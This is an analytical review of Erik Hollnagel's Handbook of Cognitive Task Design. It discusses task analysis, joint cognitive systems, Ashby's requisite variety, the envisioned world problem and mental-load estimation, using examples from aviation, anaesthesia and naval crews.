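# Erik Hollnagel's Handbook of Cognitive Task Design (2003)

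## What the handbook contains and the problem it set out to solve

The *Handbook of Cognitive Task Design* is a collection of 31 chapters on designing the work people do with machines, especially the mental work of monitoring, planning, diagnosing and deciding. Lawrence Erlbaum published it in 2003 in a series on human factors and ergonomics, the fields concerned with fitting equipment and work to people. Its editor, Erik Hollnagel, was then professor of human-machine interaction at Linköping University in Sweden. He had previously worked at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, according to the career summary on the PreAccident Investigation Podcast. Twenty years before the handbook, he and David Woods had founded cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and technology as one working system. He later became known for resilience engineering. Its basic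 idea, as he described it in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), is that success and failure come about in much the same way, so safety researchers should study how work goes well as well as how it fails.

The *Handbook of Cognitive Task Design* (Hollnagel, 2003) has three parts. The first has ten chapters on theories, covering subjects as varied as group work over computer networks, mental workload and aircraft landing. The second has twelve chapters on methods, with applications in military command, process plants and aerospace. The last has nine field studies, including one of track-maintenance trains and one of pilots surprised by their automation. The publisher aimed the book at graduate students and above.

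Hollnagel introduces the idea of cognitive task design in the opening chapter, his "Prolegomenon" (introductory essay), and defines it largely by contrast with older methods.

### Task analysis

A task analyst breaks a job into parts to find out where it goes wrong, or might, and what to do about it. The best-known method is hierarchical task analysis, which the psychologist John Annett helped invent. In the handbook's second chapter, *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003) traces the method to the automation of the 1950s, which reduced physical effort but increased the mental effort of monitoring and controlling machinery. The established technique, the study of a worker's motions, dated from around 1911 and was of little use for analysing such work. Annett and his colleagues developed their alternative in the 1960s, at first to train people who ran steel and petrochemical plants.

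They began with goals instead of actions, because people in a complex job reach the same goal by different routes on different days, so a list of what they did can be misleading. The unit of analysis is an "operation", which has a goal, an input (the circumstances that make the goal active), an action, and feedback that shows the goal has been reached. In the textbook example of hammering in a nail, the carpenter checks whether the nail is flush, hits it if not, and repeats until it is.

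Annett borrows a supermarket checkout from a book by Andrew Shepherd to show how operations nest. The top goal is to carry out checkout operations. Under it sit five subgoals:

- set the till at the start of the shift
- deal with customers' purchases
- complete till operations at the end of the shift
- clean the conveyor
- refer problems to a supervisor

Dealing with purchases splits in turn into six subgoals, including pricing each item, and entering a price splits further. Every level also has a "plan", a rule for when to carry out each subgoal. The plan for entering a price includes three checks, for loose goods, a missing bar code, and a bar code that won't scan. The analyst writes beside the boxes what needs fixing. In Shepherd's version, some cashiers are poor at asking customers whether they want help with packing, and they need more training in spotting forged notes and coins.

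This could go on forever, so the analyst needs a rule for stopping. Annett's is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure, *p* × *c*, is acceptably low. Behind the search for large sources of error is a piece of arithmetic from the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis. If the errors of a system's components are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

σ²(total) = σ²(1) + σ²(2) + … + σ²(n)

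Suppose one component has a typical error of 3 units and another of 1. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. Halving the larger error cuts the variance to 3.25, while removing the smaller one only cuts it to 9. It is therefore better to find and reduce the big sources of error than to work on the small ones.

Annett acknowledges problems with the method in practice. A survey of 30 task analyses in the defence industry found that only half specified a stop rule. In an experiment, students with some training in the method had to analyse painting a door or making a cup of tea, and did poorly, particularly at building the hierarchy. Better training helped, though problems remained. The last step of the procedure is to test whether the proposed remedy works, but Annett says that analysts rarely, if ever, report the results. His best evidence for the method is thirty years of continued use, which shows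 that practitioners find it useful but not that its recommendations are right.

### From tasks to thinking

A plan such as "if the bar code fails to read, key in the item code" only works if the cashier knows what a failed read looks like and where to find the code. Annett says that hierarchical task analysis anticipated, in this respect, the need for cognitive task analysis. Hollnagel quotes a definition by Susan Chipman, Jan Maarten Schraagen and Valerie Shalin, who describe cognitive task analysis as extending traditional task analysis to the "knowledge, thought processes, and goal structures" that underlie observable performance.

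That knowledge can be hard to get at. Annett recalls a case in which even skilled operators were unclear about which cues they used to reach an important decision. Experimenters blocked certain sources of information and found that the operator was unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product. An interview alone would probably have missed this, as would a list of actions. A designer who moved the operator to a quiet control room would have removed the cue without knowing it existed.

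### What cognitive systems engineering objected to

By the early 1980s, some researchers thought that studying the operator's mental processes more closely was not enough. In *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011), Baxter names three problems that led to the new approach. Computers were making workplaces more complex. Organisations were deploying the new technology badly, and failures were increasing; Baxter's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The models available for describing such systems were mostly linear, including the one that treated people as fairly simple information processors.

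Jens Rasmussen, a control engineer whose work on nuclear plants shaped the field, had a more specific worry, which Flach (2017) summarises in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*. Automation was moving operators out of direct control and into supervision, planning and maintenance. Sooner or later the automatic systems would meet situations their designers had not foreseen, and the operators would then have to work out what was wrong and invent a response. Rasmussen thought a computer aid could help them if its designer correctly predicted the strategy they would choose. If the designer guessed wrong, the operators might be worse off than without the aid.

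Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of the 1983 paper that gave the field its name, objected to the usual practice of describing people and machines at the physical and physiological level and assuming that the whole system could be taken apart on mechanistic principles. They wanted to describe the system by its cognitive functions, such as planning an action and changing the plan. They also noted that, while operators were commonly said to carry a model of the machine in their heads, the machine also embodies an image of the operator, because its designer built it for a certain kind of user. The designer therefore has to match that image to how real users think, as well as to how they see and reach.

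Hollnagel gives a blunter account on his Linköping laboratory's web page. The information-processing view had stressed the physical separateness of humans and machines, and had turned researchers inward to "cognition in the mind". At work, he replies, thinking usually involves several people and artefacts spread over space and time. (An artefact, in his usage, is anything designed for use, including procedures, rules and organisations.)

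Flach quotes Hollnagel on two ways to read the name "cognitive systems engineering". It can mean systems engineering done from a cognitive point of view, or the engineering of cognitive systems. Hollnagel and Woods meant the second, with people and machines together as the system. Flach complains that many practitioners still take the first reading and apply ordinary systems engineering to the "cognitive components" of a larger whole. A reader who takes cognitive task design to be about the human component alone will miss what Hollnagel is proposing in the handbook.

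### Two changes in work

Hollnagel begins his case for cognitive task design with the shift from mainly manual to mainly mental work in the twentieth century, particularly after 1950. Many manual tasks disappeared, and technology changed most of those that remained. His example is again the supermarket checkout, where the work is still largely manual but depends on machinery.

Information technology also let machines amplify or replace human thinking, as they had done with muscle since the industrial revolution. A designer may therefore be creating a machine that both does cognitive tasks itself and changes the cognitive tasks of its users.

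Hollnagel concludes from this that the methods for describing and designing work must change too. Cognitive task analysis had treated mental tasks as an addition to manual ones, with an extra set of techniques. He thinks that is too small a correction, because the changes affect work as a whole, not only the human part. Cognitive task design should cover mental work by people, machines and the two together over a system's whole life, from the first specification through training and daily operation to maintenance and upgrades.

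The historical claim is plausible but thinly supported in the chapter. Hollnagel gives no figures on employment or the content of jobs. He cites two very large handbooks on human-computer interaction and ergonomics to show how much had changed, but these are better evidence that a research field had grown. Annett's history of the steel and petrochemical plants supports the claim more directly, at least for industrial work.

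Hollnagel also jumps from the spread of machines into nearly all work to the conclusion that cognitive tasks are everywhere and that designing work *is* cognitive task design. He later goes further, arguing that any intentional change to a system alters people's working conditions, and hence their cognitive tasks, so all design is cognitive task design whether the designer knows it or not. This is true if the term covers even slight effects on how people think about their work, but a term that broad doesn't help a designer tell which changes need careful study.

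### A perspective, not a discipline or a method

Although Hollnagel defines the subject broadly, he does not want cognitive task design to become a scientific field, and says that would be a sign of "failure rather than success". Since the mid-1970s, researchers had attached the word "cognitive" to ergonomics, tools, agents, reliability and much else until it had nearly lost its meaning, though he notes that they sometimes had considerable success in getting funding this way. Another field with the word in its name would add to the confusion. He thinks designers already do cognitive task design, or ought to, without having a precise name for it.

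Cognitive task design is a way of looking at design that a team can combine with whatever methods it already uses. It has no techniques of its own, unlike cognitive task analysis, a loose collection of techniques with a shared aim that Hollnagel is willing to call a distinct methodology. In cognitive task design, the team considers how using an artefact changes the way people think about and organise their work, as well as how they handle the artefact itself. Designers usually focus on the handling. They produce interfaces, manuals and procedures that describe how to use an artefact, but seldom consider how people will plan around it. Hollnagel wants them to consider this deliberately, where at present it happens by chance.

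Cognitive task design differs from cognitive task analysis mostly in that it deals with future work rather than existing work. An analyst asks what the people doing a job know and how they think. Hollnagel emphasises potential performance, which covers both what the work will be like once the new system is in place and what it should be like. For example, an analyst can find out how a cashier recognises a forged note. But if the shop plans to replace its cashiers with one attendant watching several self-service tills, the designer needs to know how that attendant will notice trouble, and nobody is doing that job yet, so the designer can't observe it.

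Hollnagel acknowledges earlier work with principles similar to those of cognitive task design, including Pelle Ehn and Jonas Löwgren's "design for quality-in-use". He also concedes that calling the perspective "unified" is a postulate, and that it might be more correct to say it *should become* unified. Task analysts had also considered future systems. Annett, for example, recommends studying a comparable existing system when designing a new one, and asking its designers "what if" questions. Hollnagel's contribution is to insist that the new system will change the work the analyst studied, so findings about the old work cannot simply carry over.

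### Reception

The reviews that the publisher chose to quote are favourable. *Ergonomics in Design* recommended the book as a sampling of the state of the art. The *American Journal of Psychology* praised the quality of the chapters but noted how many examples came from specialised domains such as aviation and the military. *HCI International News* called it everything you always wanted to know about "cognitive task analysis or 'cognitive systems engineering'", although Hollnagel's opening pages distinguish his approach from cognitive task analysis.

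The table of contents makes the mix-up easy to understand. Hollnagel included several methods that already had names, among them hierarchical task analysis, course-of-action analysis, applied cognitive work analysis and groupware task analysis. As editor, he offered a perspective rather than a method, so contributors were free to bring the methods they already had.

The argument is therefore Hollnagel's own, and the rest of the handbook's 31 chapters are more useful for testing it than as its continuation. The disagreement starts in the second chapter. Hollnagel says that cognitive task design does not aim to design cognitive tasks as such, if that means people's knowledge, thought processes and goals. Annett uses "cognitive task" in something close to that ordinary sense. In his account, the analyst finds the source of error, then redesigns the operator's cognitive task to remove it, through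 better equipment, procedures or training.

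## Cognition as the ability to keep control, and the joint cognitive system

Annett and Hollnagel disagree about cognitive tasks partly because they define cognition differently. Annett takes it to be something that goes on in the operator's head, while Hollnagel wants a definition that also covers machines, teams and organisations.

### Defining cognition by performance

Hollnagel starts from the everyday meaning of cognition, the processes by which people acquire, organise and use knowledge. He admits to being tempted by the psychologist James Reason's description of it as whatever goes on "between the ears". That description leads easily to what Hollnagel calls the "axiomatic" position, that humans have cognition and so whatever they do has a cognitive component.

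Hollnagel has two complaints about the argument that everything people do has a cognitive component because people have cognition. First, it doesn't explain what cognition is. People also have motives and emotions, so by the same reasoning everything they do has a motivational and an emotional component, which is true but uninformative. Second, the argument is hard to extend to a machine or an organisation, because it attributes cognition to people only because they are human.

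Hollnagel's alternative begins with how people perform. Their actions are usually orderly and goal-directed, and an observer can see this without knowing what is happening inside them. The same is true of organisations, animals and some artefacts ("a growing number, but still not many"). If such performance is the mark of cognition, any system that performs this way has cognition, whatever it is made of. He therefore defines cognition as a characteristic of a system's performance, "namely the ability to maintain control".

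The objection that the axiomatic position excludes machines and organisations works only if they should count as cognitive, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. Someone who believes that only creatures with minds can think will see no problem with excluding them, and Hollnagel doesn't refute that view. He calls his own definition "pragmatic", and it is best read as a proposal that designers will do better work if they use the word "cognition" his way.

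In the early 1980s, Hollnagel and Woods described a cognitive system differently, as one whose behaviour is goal oriented, uses knowledge of the world and is "based on symbol manipulation" (quoted by Flach in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*). By 2003 Hollnagel had dropped symbol manipulation, which is a claim about how the system works internally.

### Is a thermostat cognitive?

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. This is feedback control, which corrects an error after it appears. Hollnagel and Lind describe control as involving a process (here, the room), a source of disturbances (the cold weather), and a controller (the thermostat) that adjusts the process to meet a goal.

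Hollnagel writes in the prolegomenon that any system that can maintain control "is therefore potentially cognitive or has cognition". A thermostat meets this criterion, but it does no cognitive task according to his earlier list of what such tasks involve. The list includes planning, which goes beyond "complex reactions", and feedforward control, which acts on the cause of a disturbance before the error appears. A thermostat does not, for example, turn on the heating in response to a snow forecast.

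The two statements are inconsistent as written. The word "potentially" helps a little because it might mean that keeping control is necessary for cognition but not enough, but "or has cognition" drops that qualification. The simplest fix is to read "maintain control" to mean keeping control by anticipation as well as correction. An observer can still check this from performance alone, by watching whether the heating comes on before the room gets cold.

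Planning is harder to observe. A heater on a timer warms the house before anyone wakes up, and so does one that has learned the household's habits. They look the same until the household changes its routine and only the second one adapts. Hollnagel and Woods later defined a cognitive system as one that "can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" to keep order in the face of disturbance. This definition excludes the thermostat and the timer but includes the learning heater. It seems better than the handbook's definition, although it replaces planning with learning as the criterion.

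For design, the difference between correcting and anticipating matters much more than how we classify a thermostat, because a system that can only correct must wait for an error before it acts. That delay is acceptable when a room gets chilly, but not when an aircraft is flying towards a storm.

### Why the individual user is the wrong unit

A joint cognitive system consists of people and technology working towards a common goal, described as a single system that keeps control of what it does. Hollnagel argues that analysing people and technology separately had made the interaction between them look like the most important thing to study. He wants designers to focus instead on what the person and machine achieve together. He calls them "equal" partners, to be described on equal terms, and warns against describing people as machines or machines as people.

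*Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations* (Harris, 2013) gives an example from an airliner. The weather radar detects a storm ahead and shows it on a display. The first officer sees it and starts working out a new route. Before the first officer mentions it, the captain notices what the first officer is doing, realises they will have to change course, and starts a diversion.

The captain learned about the storm by watching the first officer. If a new cockpit moved the first officer's planning onto a private screen, each pilot might find the equipment easier to use, but the aircraft might turn later. A designer who studied only the first officer's use of the radar would ask whether the display was easy to read, which is worth asking but would not reveal this problem.

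Radio speech shows something similar on a larger scale. In his lecture *Human factors in control* (2023), Hollnagel compares a standard instruction from an air traffic controller near Frankfurt, which takes 4.7 seconds to say, with the shortened version controllers use, which takes 3.0. An arriving aircraft needs about 14 transmissions, so 50 arrivals an hour need roughly 700, and saving one second on each frees more than 11 minutes of every hour. If every message were as long as the example, the standard wording would take about 55 minutes of each hour and the shortened version 35, not counting the time pilots need to read instructions back.

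Someone watching one controller and one pilot would see a breach of the rules on standard wording, which exist for good safety reasons. A designer has to look at the whole flow of arrivals to see what the breach achieves. Enforcing the standard phrases without changing anything else could leave the controllers with less time to deal with trouble.

Hollnagel describes this change of focus as a move from "microcognition" to "macrocognition". Microcognition is what goes on in people's heads, the subject of cognitive task analysis. In the 1990s he used macrocognition to mean thinking in realistic tasks, as opposed to controlled experiments. In the handbook he ties it more specifically to the "requisite variety" of the joint system.

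### Requisite variety

The term comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In 1956 he published the principle that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

The simplest form of the principle assumes only that, under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Suppose there are six possible disturbances and three possible responses, with the letters a to f standing for outcomes.

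| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | e | c |
| 2 | **b** | f | d |
| 3 | c | **a** | e |
| 4 | d | **b** | f |
| 5 | e | c | **a** |
| 6 | f | d | **b** |

The controller sees the disturbance and picks a response from that row. It would like to get outcome *a* every time. But *a* appears only once in each column, because of the assumption, so three responses can turn at most three disturbances into *a*. The other three must end in something else. By choosing the entries in bold, the controller can hold the results to two outcomes, *a* and *b*, and no strategy can do better. In general:

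number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Here that is 6 ÷ 3 = 2. To get a single outcome every time, the controller would need six responses.

Ashby's law is often written with logarithms, which turn the division into subtraction. The online cybernetics reference *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V(E) is the variety left in what the controller is trying to keep steady, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the responses. K is buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any action from the controller. A well-insulated house has more buffering than a tent, so its heating has less temperature change to correct.

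For Hollnagel, the responses can come from anywhere in the joint system. A pilot may know one response to a problem, the autopilot may have another, and a written procedure may add a third. Designers can use this idea to check new equipment, since automation that handles four situations well may still leave the joint system worse off if the pilots, out of practice, forget how to handle five others.

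But a designer can rarely count disturbances and responses in real work, and Ashby's assumption often fails. Just before landing, a pilot can respond to a gust, a blocked runway or a badly judged approach by climbing away and trying again, so one response covers many disturbances with much the same result. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the principle "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical law may cause designers to miss options for effective control.

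Dewhurst is right about the logic. The result above follows from counting, given the assumption, but that doesn't show that the assumption holds in a cockpit. Designers can still draw a more modest conclusion, that a system with only one way to respond to several situations that need different treatment will handle some of them badly. It is therefore worth finding out which ones.

### Drawing the boundary

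Designing people and technology as one system requires deciding what belongs to it. In his 2023 lecture, Hollnagel bases this decision on two questions: whether an object matters to the joint system's ability to keep control, and whether the joint system can effectively control that object. The examples below apply his rule to an airliner's crew trying to reach their destination safely.

| | Matters for keeping control | Doesn't matter |
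|---|---|---|
| **Can be controlled** | Must be included: the autopilot, the route-planning computer | May be included: the coffee machine in the galley |
| **Can't be controlled** | Should be controlled indirectly if feasible: air traffic control, the weather | Should be excluded: a storm on another continent |

The two pilots are part of the joint system from the start, since the purpose is to describe what they and their equipment do together. Air traffic control matters a great deal to them. They can't tell it what to do, but they have some indirect control over its instructions because they can ask for a different height or route. The weather fits awkwardly in the same cell because no crew can influence a storm, even indirectly. They can control their exposure to it by carrying spare fuel, watching the radar and flying round it.

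What belongs to the joint system depends on the question being asked. For someone studying how a region keeps all its aircraft apart, the controllers, radios and aircraft are inside the system, and the weather is still outside. Following Hollnagel, Harris compares the air transport system to the skins of an onion and says that the unit of analysis determines where the boundary lies. On the ground, according to *Work with Technology*, the boundary sometimes coincides with the walls of a control room but often has to include management, training, safety policies and software design as well.

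The boundary of a joint system can also move because the work changes. *Flight decks and free flight* (Hollnagel, 2007) considers the plan to let aircraft choose their own routes more freely. Research had understandably concentrated on the effects on pilots, but Hollnagel argues that researchers first need to understand how the plan would change the boundaries of the joint systems and the demands on control. For example, if a crew takes over some of the job of staying clear of other aircraft, the equipment that tracks those aircraft becomes part of what the crew must control.

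Pilots also move between systems. *Mixed-fleet flying in commercial aviation* raises the question of whether the joint-system approach still works when a pilot flies slightly different aircraft within one roster. An analyst can use the table to identify what belongs to one aircraft's cockpit, but it is less helpful for habits the pilot brings from another aircraft.

In 2009, Leena Norros and Leo Salo of the Finnish research centre VTT raised a more basic objection. They had at first assumed that the joint cognitive system included its environment, since its goals lie out in the world, but then noticed that Hollnagel and Woods put the environment outside the system, with a boundary that depends on the purpose of the analysis. Norros and Salo would rather start from the activity people are engaged in, and treat the people, their tools and the environment as one system organised by what the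 people are trying to achieve. They also want to know what the work means to the people doing it, because that explains why people keep doing it in a certain way. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (Naikar and colleagues, 2023) takes up part of this objection.

The analyst chooses which function to study, and studying an airline's fuel costs would give a different system from studying its passengers' safety. But once the function is fixed, the analyst doesn't decide whether a crew can control the weather, so the objection that the analyst chooses the boundary is weaker than it sounds. Keeping the weather outside the system is also useful because a designer needs to know what the crew can control and what they can only prepare for, and that distinction is easier to miss when everything is in one system. The analyst still considers the environment, because the crew has to deal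 with it.

Hollnagel's approach is less able to explain what an action means to the people involved. His shortened radio message begins with "Gude", a local greeting that a controller who only wanted to save time would leave out. Perhaps it keeps up goodwill with pilots, or reassures them that they are talking to someone familiar, but a description of performance and control can't settle which. Someone would have to ask the controllers. Hollnagel's approach allows this, but the four-way table doesn't prompt it, so a designer could easily remove something that the people involved value for good reason.

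### What does the word "cognitive" add?

Another doubt is whether the word "cognitive" adds anything here. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, the philosopher Olle Blomberg examines a related theory, distributed cognition, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed by watching a navigation team on a US Navy ship.

Near land, the team had to mark the ship's position on a chart every few minutes. Two sailors each sighted a landmark through a telescopic instrument and reported its direction by telephone. A third wrote the figures in a log, and a fourth drew the two directions as lines on the chart, which crossed at the ship's position. Each step was trivial for the person who did it, and together the team computed the ship's position. Hutchins went further and claimed that the team as a whole literally had memory, perception and even confirmation bias.

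Blomberg agrees that the procedure is a computation, but he asks why anyone should also call it cognitive and whether doing so helps explain human thinking. One can accept that the team computes, or that a person's thinking sometimes extends into a notebook, without accepting that the team has a memory of its own. He cites another philosopher, Robert Rupert, who sees no explanatory benefit in treating such groups as cognitive systems.

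In 2011 Blomberg examined what designers gain from this vocabulary, including the term "joint cognitive systems". He defended an "expansive but deflated" conception of cognition, mainly on practical grounds. On this view, designers may apply the word "cognition" broadly, as long as they don't think they have discovered where minds really end. He concluded from the philosophical debate that the skin and skull are not a special boundary. This lets designers look beyond the individual, but it doesn't establish how far they should look.

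Hollnagel can accept nearly all of this. His definition was already fairly modest, since it requires the joint system to keep control but not to remember or perceive anything. Naikar and colleagues report that Hollnagel and Woods did not intend to give the impression of a "cognitive view of systems". The practical gain comes from treating the crew and the aircraft as one unit and checking whether they turn in time. A designer could do that and call the unit just a "joint system", and Hollnagel himself sometimes puts "cognitive" in brackets.

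Blomberg's objection is therefore a good reason not to insist on the word, but it leaves the method mostly intact. Applying the word equally to people and machines can also make them look interchangeable, which is the opposite of what Hollnagel wanted when he warned against describing people as machines or machines as people.

### Many people, many machines

Neelam Naikar, who studies how military and emergency teams organise themselves, and her colleagues use the concept of the joint cognitive system to criticise current thinking about AI. They argue that most models of people working with automation assume one person, one machine and one well-defined task. Disaster response and military operations involve several teams and many machines, and the tasks keep changing.

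One example is a hypothetical ambulance service with an AI dispatcher. Two calls come in, one for a fractured leg and one for a heart attack. The AI sends the nearest ambulance with a first-aider to the leg, and the nearest with someone trained in resuscitation to the heart attack. A human dispatcher notices that the first-aider's ambulance is closer to the heart attack and sends both ambulances there, so that the first-aider can help until the other crew arrives. On another call, the AI picks the fastest route, but a dispatcher overhears that a road is blocked and suggests a detour. The driver cuts through a golf course instead, and the AI works out a new route from there.

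The AI, the dispatcher, the driver and a colleague who happened to be talking nearby all contributed to the route, so asking whether the dispatcher should accept or reject the AI's recommendation leaves out most of how it was chosen. In Hollnagel's terms, they are the joint system, and what matters is whether the ambulance arrives in time.

The example is invented, but Naikar and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of scheduling for military transport. The machine's schedules were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. When people could adjust the machine's settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range of plans than they might have alone. AI has improved a lot since then, but a better planner would still produce the wrong schedule if nobody told it that the priorities had changed.

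Hollnagel's account is also dated here. In his 2023 lecture he still says that machines are reactive and humans proactive. But Naikar and colleagues describe grandmasters of chess and Go who couldn't tell whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake. A program that plays at that level is looking ahead, which is a cognitive task by the handbook's test. The handbook's definition fits such programs better than the lecture does, because it doesn't depend on which partner does the planning.

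Air traffic controllers have taken up the idea for similar reasons. Their international federation, IFATCA, issued guidance on the design and use of *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024). The working group behind the guidance reported to the federation's 2024 conference that machine learning and AI would bring new challenges to controllers' working environment.

Naikar and colleagues say that Hollnagel and Woods offer no clear path from observing joint systems to building them. They also point out that a designer can't only treat people and machines as a single entity, because at some stage the designer has to decide who could do what, and what skills and equipment each of them needs. Harris sees "almost a fundamental contradiction" between the holistic analysis and the work of design, which means breaking a system into parts and specifying how they interact.

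Naikar and colleagues propose to fill the gap with cognitive work analysis, a method that Rasmussen and others developed. The analyst starts with the purposes and limits of the work, then considers what activity it needs and what strategies are possible before asking which people or machines could carry it out. The analyst therefore considers the whole system for longer and does not rule out strategies that people currently avoid because they take too much effort. Designers have used parts of the method successfully, including for teams on maritime surveillance aircraft, but Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet demonstrated it for the self-organising teams of people and AI they have in mind. Analysing a whole ambulance service also takes far more work than analysing one dispatcher at a screen.

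## How a new tool changes the work it was designed for

New equipment changes how the people in a joint system work, however widely the designer draws the system's boundary. Hollnagel builds cognitive task design around this fact, which also creates his hardest problem.

### From handling to planning

Hollnagel begins with the principle that every artefact affects how people use it. Some effects concern handling, such as which button to press. Others concern how people plan and organise their use of the artefact, and these can change parts of the work that don't directly involve the new tool, sometimes long before anyone notices.

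Designers mostly specify how people handle a tool, but Hollnagel thinks the tool may affect their planning as much or more. He wants to know how using a thing changes the way people see it. He distinguishes this from usability and usefulness, which researchers had already studied at length and which both focus on direct use.

In 1996, for example, Richard Cook and David Woods described how anaesthetic teams adapted to new equipment for monitoring heart surgery patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, where a machine takes over from the heart and lungs. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) retell the case in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. The teams had to catch rapid changes in blood pressure, which the equipment allowed only after an elaborate set-up before each operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the pressure sensors mechanically and electronically, assigned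 the channels to a window with a fixed scale, and called up that window on the screen. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although technicians had to set it up again for every patient.

The "work effect zone" is the prolegomenon's term for the whole area of work that an artefact influences, according to Jacques Leplat's review of the handbook. For the monitor, this zone includes preparing the display before the operation, reading it, and coordinating with others, because the anaesthetist now depends on a technician to label each channel correctly. The zone probably extends further, since the hospital has to teach new staff the set-up, allow time for it between operations, and decide what to do in an emergency when there is no time. These wider effects are inferences, but a designer could check them by asking the staff.

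A usability test that began with the screen already configured would have missed nearly all of this.

### Is all design cognitive task design?

Hollnagel argues that all design is cognitive task design because any change to a system "inevitably" alters people's work. In 2024, Hollnagel and Dekker repeated that nobody can design an artefact without also doing cognitive task design.

The word "inevitably" fits the monitor, but it hardly fits a minor change such as repainting the operating theatre's door. Because Hollnagel allows for latent effects, a designer who looks for a change and finds none has not refuted him, since the change may not be visible yet.

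His narrower claim, that effects on planning can match or exceed effects on handling, is easier to test and more useful, because the designer then knows to check planning as well as handling. The work effect zone helps in the same way if the designer uses it to ask who prepares the tool, who relies on its output, and who loses a source of information. The designer still has to decide how far to follow each effect, and Annett's stopping rule for task analysis, based on the probability and cost of failure, would work for this too.

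### The envisioned world problem

The designer has to trace these effects before the tool exists. Hollnagel uses Woods's term "envisioned world problem" for the problem of applying an analysis of current work to a design that will transform that work. He also calls it a paradox, because the finished artefact changes the conditions its designers took for granted. Someone who watched anaesthetists before the new monitor arrived would not have seen the routine for building the normal screen.

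One objection is that if the tool changes the practice, designers can't learn how to design the tool by studying present practice, so cognitive task analysis fails exactly when they want it.

The objection is too strong, because a new tool leaves some of the work unchanged. With the new monitor, blood pressure could still change quickly, and somebody still had to notice. A designer who learned this from the old practice would have had good reason to put a fixed-scale display on the screen from the start.

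Some habits of skilled people may also carry over to a new tool, if the analyst describes them generally enough. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, recounts a 1994 study by Yan Xiao of how anaesthetists prepare for operations. Xiao used field notes and recordings to identify habits such as filling syringes in advance and laying them out systematically. He then described their purposes, which included reminding the anaesthetist of things and moving work out of busy periods. His final description, which doesn't mention syringes, is that experienced practitioners simplify their responses by anticipating situations, preparing mentally and reorganising the workspace. A designer could have guessed from this that anaesthetists would rearrange a new monitor before an operation, but not that doing so would take a technician and several steps.

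A designer can't simply rely on a list of what will stay the same, because such guesses can easily be wrong. Sanderson explains that Woods thinks the people, the tools and the demands of a job are too closely linked for an analyst to study each one alone and then combine the results.

### Treating designs as hypotheses

Woods proposes testing the guesses. He wrote, in a line Sanderson quotes, "Designs are hypotheses about how artifacts shape cognition and collaboration." The designer states what people should be able to do with the tool, builds enough of it to try, and watches real practitioners use it.

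Sanderson's example is an experiment Kim Vicente published in 1991, comparing two displays for controlling a thermodynamic process. Vicente theorised that operators handle the unexpected better when they can reason from an understanding of the process, and that a display organised from the system's purposes down to its physical parts helps them do so. Only one display followed this theory. If operators had done equally well with both, that would have counted against the theory.

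Woods's chapter in the handbook, *Discovering How Distributed Cognitive Systems Work* (2003), applies the idea to "staged worlds", studies in which researchers put qualified practitioners through realistic situations with tools typical of their work. Staging them is quicker than waiting for the same situations to arise on the job.

Flach, Morison and colleagues (2021) take a similar approach to designing software. *Team Decision Making in Designing Software for Joint Cognitive Systems* describes how their company keeps analysing the work while it builds the product. Their prototypes range from a sketch on a napkin to working code. Rough ones can be especially useful, because people are reluctant to suggest changes to something that looks finished. They add that most work keeps changing anyway, as markets and technology change. They call their process "mindful muddling", say they are still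 novices at it, and don't compare its results with those of other design methods.

A trial of a prototype may last an afternoon, while a habit like the normal screen develops over many operations. The designer therefore learns some things only after release, when the tool is expensive to change and people have built their routines around it.

### Requisite imagination

In their handbook chapter, Anthony Adamski and Ron Westrum suggest another reply, which is that designers should have "requisite imagination", the deliberate anticipation of what might go wrong. The designer of the monitor might ask, for example, what happens if a technician puts the wrong label on a pressure channel. Asking such questions takes little effort and can reveal problems that don't come up in testing.

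But Hollnagel and Dekker relate requisite imagination to "work-as-imagined", their name for people's assumptions about how work is or should be done. They think these assumptions will always differ from how people actually work. The designer of the monitor might well have imagined a wrong label without expecting staff to rebuild the display before every operation. Requisite imagination therefore seems more useful for deciding what to test than for concluding that a design is safe.

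### Estimating mental load in advance

In *Cognitive task load analysis*, Neerincx (2003) uses three factors to calculate the mental load of jobs that nobody does yet. Neerincx worked at the Dutch research organisation TNO.

Neerincx uses three factors. The first is the percentage of time a person is occupied. The second is the level of information processing, which he takes from Rasmussen. People perform some actions automatically and others by following a known rule. The most demanding actions require them to analyse a new problem and plan a solution, so Neerincx measures the percentage of these actions. The third factor is the number of times a person switches between "task sets", turning from one goal, with its own knowledge and equipment, to another.

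Different combinations cause different problems:

| Problem | Time occupied | Level of processing | Task switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underload | Low | Low | Low |
| Failing vigilance | High | Low | Low |
| Cognitive lock-up (staying with one task while a more urgent one waits) | High | Any | High |
| Overload | High | High | High |

Overload can occur at any moment, but underload takes time to develop. The performance of someone who only watches a process can decline after ten minutes.

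Neerincx's main case is a control system for a new frigate of the Royal Netherlands Navy, which wanted smaller crews to manage its future ships. The analysts broke down the crew's tasks, listed the events that would trigger them and sketched about 40 scenarios. They analysed two in detail, a galley fire in harbour with a small crew and very severe wartime damage with a full crew. Navy experts estimated the fastest and slowest time for each action and the level of thinking it needed. These estimates produced four timelines, from about 18 minutes for the fastest response to the fire to about 72 minutes for the slowest response to the war damage.

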